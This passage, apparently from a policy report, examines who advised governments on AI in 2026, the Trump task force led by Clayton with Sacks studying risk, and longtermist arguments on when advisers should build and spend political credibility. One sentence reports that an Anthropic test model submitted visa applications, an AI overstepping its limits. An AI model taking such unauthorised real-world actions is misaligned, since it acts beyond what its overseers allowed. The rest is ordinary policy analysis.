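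The two outsiders who joined the officials were Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, who was secretary of state under George W. Bush, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

| Who | Where governments heard them in 2026 | Earlier tie or standing |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | UN Security Council; White House | Heads of leading companies; both at the White House in May 2023 |
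| Geoffrey Hinton | Members of Congress | Scientific standing; public event with Sanders in 2025 |
| Jay Clayton | Chair of the task force | Office in Trump's first term |
| David Sacks | Outside participant; risk study | Raised money for Trump in 2024; former White House adviser |
| Condoleezza Rice | Outside participant | Former secretary of state; no close tie to Trump documented |

Rice's inclusion is the hardest to explain by loyalty. In October 2016 she wrote that Trump should not be president and should withdraw. She has since become director of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, helped lead the university's yearly review of new technologies, and sat on the board of an AI software company. Her reputation in foreign policy was about twenty years old and had survived a public break with the man she was now advising. That is unusually durable, but few people have run the State Department.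 Her inclusion also doesn't show that anyone takes her advice.

### What Sacks's appointment means

Sacks resigned as czar in March 2026 but remained co-chair of the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the network that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic". The same week, he suggested that an Anthropic researcher's much-publicised resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

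At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked the science council for a report on AI risk. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. On 16 October, Clayton said that Sacks would lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The council's members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies had signed the September accord.

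Sacks's relationship with Trump had outlasted his job and put him in charge of a question on which he had already announced an opinion. Readers will learn very little if his report finds the risks exaggerated, because he would probably have said so whatever the evidence, but a finding that they are serious could persuade Republicans whom Hinton never would. People who want strong safeguards may therefore gain more from getting good evidence to Sacks's staff than from another letter signed by people who agree with them.

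### Whom the task force has consulted

The White House promised broad consultation. Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds civil liberties advocates and state law enforcement to the list. Kupor told Axios that he would start with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, while the committee stayed in close touch with the AI companies.

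The best-documented consultation so far is with the companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a meeting in early December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January. Only signatories attended because the meeting was about carrying out the accord, so the guest list alone is not evidence that the task force has shut others out. But the White House has not given a similar account of a meeting with consumer groups or churches. In 2023 the British department at least published a list of the groups that came to Bletchley.

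The task force also wants information that only the companies have. Michael is designing a system for them to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They discussed no new laws, and according to the Hindustan Times, officials expect industry to lead in managing risks. A government that depends on companies to report and fix problems will still need to talk to them, however little it trusts them.

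The 120 days end around 12 February 2027, although the charter allows for more time. The final report may list other people the group met, so it would be unfair to judge the consultation closed before the report comes out.

### What carried over from 2023

Ties based on a company's position in the industry lasted best. Seven companies made promises to Biden in July 2023, and four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were at the task force's meeting in December 2026. Another, Inflection, lost its founders and much of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, and seems to have lost its access when it stopped competing at the frontier. The companies didn't have to be believed to get this access, because the government needed their cooperation in both years. That is why Biden's staff met Anthropic when it was two years old, and why the later administration met it after a public feud.

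Scientific standing also lasted, but it mostly gave access to other policymakers. Hinton was heard in Congress, and Bengio, who kept his role in Britain, also briefed the UN Security Council in September 2025. Neither is among the people reported as members or outside participants of Trump's task force. In 2023 their reputations were not tied to either party. By 2026 some Republicans associated warnings like theirs with regulation they disliked, so even a Nobel Prize may have carried less weight in one part of Washington than in another.

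Whether personal ties survived a change of government depended on the country. In Britain, Clifford, Hogarth, Ilott and Leung kept or improved their positions after an election that removed the ministers who had first relied on them. In the United States, the known ties of Biden's advisers brought them no visible benefit with his successor. The task force named nobody from RAND, Georgetown's security centre or the Horizon fellowship, whose connections had caused controversy in 2023. Some of their former staff may be helping in less visible jobs, and specialists at CAISSI have been moving closer to the White House, but that would be due more to their skill than to whom they knew in 2023.

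Institutional reputation is harder to assess. The British institute kept its reputation, while the American one was renamed twice and its publications were stopped before it had built much of a record. METR investigated the July incident independently but needed OpenAI to give it access, so its reputation mattered to the company as well as to governments.

When governments changed, ideas did at least as well as the people who first argued for them. Before November's elections, Cruz was negotiating with the Republican Senate leader and a Democrat on a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to the second Freedom Bunker article, which cites Reuters. He had spent 2024 attacking RAND for its part in a much milder order. Nothing suggests that Matheny changed Cruz's mind. The incidents and the voters more likely did, and a proposal for government control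 over releases was already available when Cruz needed one.

The value of ties to American policymakers is about to change again. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, a few weeks before the task force is due to report. Representative Ted Lieu has promised hearings, and Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models. Former Biden officials, who have had no one in power to call for two years, will be able to call committee chairmen who remember them. Sacks will still have access to the White House, and the president can veto whatever Congress passes.

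## When is it worth building credibility early, and what does it cost?

Biden's advisers lost most of their access in one month and may get some of it back after two years. People who plan decades ahead might reasonably doubt that such unreliable relationships are worth the effort. Longtermists have written a lot about when to act on distant risks and when to prepare for them, but mostly with money and research in mind.

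### Ord, MacAskill and Trammell on timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so someone who starts early may work for ten years on the wrong problem. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

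Other work is worth more when people do it early. Ord's examples include correcting the direction of a large effort, training, and recruiting people who will recruit others. Some research also has to proceed in stages, so extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, and somebody eventually thought of sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see. Ord says people have such ideas after thinking about a problem for a long time.

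Ord's essay treats political influence as a general-purpose resource, which is less affected by nearsightedness because its owner can apply it to whatever turns out to matter. But he considers influence a good early investment only if it lasts and needs "only a small upkeep".

He recommended spending about a decade building such general resources, then doing more specific research in the decades after that. The first decade ended in 2024, a year after governments had asked for proposals. In 2023, Ben Garfinkel complained that concrete proposals were in short supply. That shortage is what one would expect if the field had followed this schedule, though there is no evidence that his centre did so deliberately.

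In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, William MacAskill (2020) asks whether longtermists should spend their resources now at all. He calls a time influential if spending directly then, rather than investing, can do a lot of expected good. He doubts that ours is among the most influential times ever. If civilisation survives, trillions of people may follow us, so the odds against our time being that influential are enormous before anyone looks at the evidence. Raising a probability of one in 100 million to one in ten takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds about ten million times. Later generations will also probably know more about how to do good, and money invested at 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

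MacAskill concedes that rapid technological change makes the present unusual. Mogensen (2022) replies in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that MacAskill's definition of "influential" is ambiguous, and criticises both of his arguments.

Advisers can use one of MacAskill's refinements without settling that dispute. He points out that influence depends on the person as well as the date, since a poor farmer in the Central African Republic may live at a decisive time and be unable to do anything about it. An adviser with contacts may be able to influence a decision when an adviser without them can't. The case for building contacts early depends on an important decision coming up while they are still good, not on this being the most important century.

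Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist, worked out the financial side of the argument in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020). In a podcast interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), he noted that American shares had returned over 7% a year for a century. At that rate, money doubles roughly every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred years. Any reason to give now has to outweigh that growth.

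### Why patience about money doesn't carry over

The EA Forum's *Patient altruism* distinguishes patient philanthropy, which is about money, from patient altruism, which also covers other resources. The difference is large for anyone saving up political contacts. If a donor leaves $36,000 in a fund earning 5% a year, it will be worth about $58,600 after ten years. An adviser who leaves 36 contacts alone for the same period and loses a third of them each year, as in the earlier example of depreciation, will have fewer than one left. To keep all 36, she has to make 12 new ones every year.

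A donor who saves his money now and pays a lobbying firm for access when a crisis comes might get a meeting, but he would still lack a record of accurate advice. He would also be bidding against companies for the same few former officials.

Trained people, published research and an organisation's reputation come closer to passing Ord's test. They need some maintenance, but they aren't lost when one minister resigns. Ord's argument therefore supports spending early on these more clearly than forming early friendships with politicians.

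Even the case for saving money is unsettled when the aim is to prevent catastrophes. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. If prevention becomes much more expensive as AI improves, a donor who earns 7% a year by waiting could still reduce risk less than by giving now.

### When the window opens too soon

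Suppose a policy window has a chance p of opening each year, and useful ties take n years to build. The chance that it opens before they are ready is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 10% annual chance and three years of building, that is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. The next table varies both numbers.

| Annual chance of a window | Ties take 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
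| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |

Ord reasons the same way in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026). He thinks there is about a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within five years. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if those five years were guaranteed. He had once assumed there was too little time left to write another book, but now thinks he gave that worry too much weight.

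The same arithmetic can help someone choose between building ties and doing direct work, such as testing a model or drafting a regulation. If the annual chance of a crisis is 10% and ties take three years to build, they are ready in time 73% of the time, so they have to be worth at least 1.4 times as much as the direct work to justify the same effort. At 20% and five years, they have to be worth about three times as much. At 30% and ten years, they have to be worth 35 times as much, so almost anyone would do better to choose the direct work.

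This leaves out the work of maintaining relationships with policymakers, which matters most when a policy window takes a long time to open. Suppose building the relationships takes one person three years of full-time work, and maintaining them takes half of that person's time until a window opens.

| Annual chance of a window | Chance of being ready | Expected effort (person-years) | Effort divided by chance of being ready |
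|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 26.5 | 28 |
| 10% | 73% | 6.4 | 9 |
| 20% | 51% | 3.7 | 7 |
| 50% | 13% | 1.9 | 15 |

Under these assumptions, building ties early is most worthwhile when a window is likely within about five to ten years. If the window is expected almost at once, an adviser will probably be too late to build them, and if the event is very rare, the adviser will spend most of a career maintaining them. These results depend heavily on how much time maintenance takes. If it took a tenth of a person's time, the last figure for the 2% case would fall from 28 to about 8, so maintenance time deserves as much thought as the odds of a crisis.

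In the examples, a missed window is a total loss, which understates the value of building ties. Half-built ties may be of some use, and another window may follow, as it did in 2026 for people who had missed 2023. The examples also overstate that value, because in them finished ties always work. They leave out an advantage of direct work too. Ord points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so an hour spent on them today may achieve more.

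People gain most from building ties with policymakers early if they have useful judgement that a stranger couldn't easily check and work on a problem that nobody can yet define precisely. People with a well-specified proposal or a rare technical skill need these ties less.

### Softening the message

In June 2023 Matt Clifford told an effective altruism conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government or going there on secondment. He said there was "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides". He also cautioned that talking up an apocalypse was not usually effective with policymakers.

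Most of this was sensible, and officials did need the help. But an adviser who follows the caution could also begin to soften what she says. Suppose she thinks AI could cause human extinction, but talks to ministers only about cyberattacks because they find those easier to accept. She hasn't lied, and cyberattacks are a real danger, but the ministers still don't know what she believes and may design a policy that deals only with hackers. Morris's model predicts that well-meaning advisers who want to remain useful will hold back in this way.

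Clifford may also have underestimated his audience. Rishi Sunak had reportedly raised the comparison with nuclear war himself a few weeks earlier, and ControlAI later persuaded many British parliamentarians to sign a statement about extinction. The caution may be more justified with ministers, who have to act on what they accept, than with backbenchers.

Pressure to stay quiet can come from colleagues as well as ministers. In 2023, an AI safety researcher told a reporter that effective altruists were "scrambling" to join the taskforce. The researcher wouldn't be named for fear of damaging their connections in the movement. This is one anonymous remark, so it can't show how common such pressure is.

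Ord's advice in *Broad Timelines* differs from Clifford's because he thinks the wait could be long. The longer it lasts, he argues, the less sense it makes to compromise one's values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments. He also warns against claims that will discredit the field if years pass without incident. People who hear a forecast for a particular year tend to treat that year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

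Stating the uncertainty helps with both problems. Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will match top human experts at nearly all mental work. His median date was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would happen within a year and another 10% that it would take more than 25. Ord thinks a clever policymaker would sum this up as having no idea when it will happen, and that this would mislead her less than "four years" would. An adviser who talks like this sounds less dramatic, but she doesn't have to hide the worst case, and she won't be proved wrong if such AI hasn't arrived by 2030.

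### Kemp's objection

Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to the secondments in 2023. He described a push to place people from existential risk organisations directly in policymaking jobs. "We can't be trusted as objective and fair regulators or scholars," he said, with such deep connections to the bodies they were trying to regulate.

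Jess Whittlestone, who was about to start her secondment from the think tank CLTR, said she shared the concern about AI companies dominating the discussion. She had been asking for more independent experts at the Bletchley summit to reduce that risk. In her view, a department that can't borrow staff from research institutes will rely more on the companies, which are less independent.

That answers part of the objection. Kemp's phrase about regulated bodies applies better to ties with AI companies than to ties with a government department, which a think tank doesn't regulate. But a scholar who helped design a policy will find it awkward to say two years later that it failed, and she may hope to be invited back. CLTR called for regulation after the summit, when the government had just declined to legislate, so working inside the department didn't stop it from disagreeing. But that disagreement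 was small, so it carried little risk for CLTR and is weak evidence of how it would behave in a serious one.

An institute can limit the damage by keeping secondments short, announcing them when they start, and having different people assess the policies its secondees helped write. This is easier for an organisation with fifty researchers than for one with five.

### Who else loses

Some drawbacks of an early network fall on people outside it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, argues that in 2023 concern about existential risk often overshadowed a long list of existing harms and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. In Washington other issues were only partly crowded out, judging by who had seats at the Senate forums. But a minister's time is limited, and an adviser deciding whether to build a relationship with her has little reason to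 consider the meetings that a trade union or a privacy group won't get as a result.

Dafoe wanted the field to resemble a metropolis with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an island. His reason was mostly self-interest, since nobody knows which dangers will matter and a narrow group will miss some. Wider membership makes a network slower to agree, which is a drawback in a crisis, but it also gives ministers a better chance of hearing an objection before they act.

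The value of ties to one party is the easiest to misjudge. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the AI he describes has a 28% chance of arriving during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. If he is right, an adviser who knows only the current administration will probably need ties to a later one when that AI arrives. But the decisions that shape the outcome could come some years before the technology does.

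Building relationships with both parties takes more work, and half of the contacts will be out of office at any time. Claiming to be nonpartisan is easier but may not work. According to Fortune (2025), when David Sacks attacked the network around effective altruism, Open Philanthropy answered that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Even if that is entirely true, it may not impress an official who remembers which president hired the network's members.

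### Insiders and campaigners

Haydn Belfield, a colleague of Kemp's who calls himself an effective altruist, said in 2023 that the British government had become more receptive to think tanks concerned with existential risk, which had been petitioning it for years. He was "not sure we've gotten any better at it" and thought the government had changed because "the world's gotten worse."

Belfield's account fits the earlier evidence that public events did more than relationships to get frontier AI onto the British agenda. ITPro Today reports that lawmakers had barely begun considering how to respond to advanced chatbots when Sunak announced his summit, so insiders still had plenty to do.

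Campaigners also say things that insiders can't easily say. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, complained that effective altruists had become "very subservient" to AI companies by mixing so closely with them. He later founded ControlAI, which didn't need any company's goodwill. AI companies have also not been dependable allies. The AI Now Institute notes that within fifteen months of telling Congress that regulation was essential, Sam Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

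Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, goes further and argues that the people trying to slow AI have only accelerated it. This claim is hard to test, because nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without the safety movement's money, recruits and publicity. But the calculations above leave out this possibility by treating wasted effort as the worst outcome of building ties.

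A field probably needs both insider work and public campaigning, but one organisation will struggle to combine them. An official who shares a confidential draft expects it to stay out of press releases, and a campaign's supporters don't want it to go quiet in return for a meeting. Separate organisations can each specialise in one approach, and a campaign for a ban may make an insider's request for mandatory testing sound moderate.

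Groups working on the same cause can also harm each other, because outsiders tend to lump them together. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, models two funders of the same cause, one more patient than the other. In the simplest cases, only the impatient funder spends at first, and the patient one starts later. The impatient funder gains by moving first, since she can shift spending towards the present and leave the patient one to fund the future.

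Campaigners and insiders may divide their work in a similar way, with campaigners making large public demands now while insiders wait. But Trammell's funders spend separate money, whereas campaigners and insiders partly share a reputation. A campaign that makes a foolish claim may use up trust that a cautious institute was saving, and the institute can't stop it. A campaign that turns out to be right may also add to the institute's credibility, even though the institute took no risk.

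### The hoarding problem

An adviser's credibility has no effect unless she uses it. But if she makes a difficult demand in one crisis, such as asking a minister to defy the industry, she may have less credibility in the next, and she can't know which crisis will matter more.

Suppose she expects four crises in her career and can make only one such demand. Each crisis has an importance between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and she learns it when the crisis arrives. If she waits for the last crisis, its importance will be 50 on average, so she should make her demand in the third only if its importance is above 50. Working backwards in the same way gives a threshold of about 63 for the second crisis and about 70 for the first.

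If her standing loses half its value between one crisis and the next, the threshold for the first crisis falls from 70 to about 27. An adviser whose influence fades quickly should therefore use it on the first reasonably serious occasion, while someone with an unusually durable reputation can wait for a more serious one.

Longtermists may object that one crisis could matter more than all the others together. That would be a reason for an adviser to wait longer, provided she could recognise that crisis when it came. MacAskill gives grounds for doubting that she could. He quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The ruler unified the country, but his dynasty collapsed about 15 years later. People tend to overrate the importance of what is happening around them, and an adviser who has trained for one kind of crisis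 will be especially quick to see it.

She can also make the opposite mistake of always expecting a bigger crisis later. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, Trammell thought that patient philanthropists should probably keep saving, because most of the damage would fall within a few years and governments were already willing to pay for the response. Wiblin and colleagues called the pandemic an example of the temptations such donors would have to resist. This may be right for a fund growing at 5% a year, but it would have been bad advice for an epidemiologist who knew a minister in February 2020. Her access was most useful in those few weeks, and governments did not already have enough early warnings.

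MacAskill argues that patient people should still spend eventually. He expects the growth of knowledge to slow, and each generation that waits has less of the future left to improve, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. For a fund that point may be centuries away, but an adviser has perhaps forty working years, and the officials who trust her have far fewer, so she has to use her credibility much sooner.

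Advisers rarely have to choose between using their credibility now and saving it for a crisis, because most advice asks little of policymakers. An adviser has no reason to ration accurate briefings. She needs to be sparing only with requests that would embarrass or endanger the people who grant them, and she can't hold even these back for long, because officials leave office. If she had held back such a request from the Biden White House in 2023 to save her standing for a worse crisis, the officials she knew there would have been gone by the end of January 2025.
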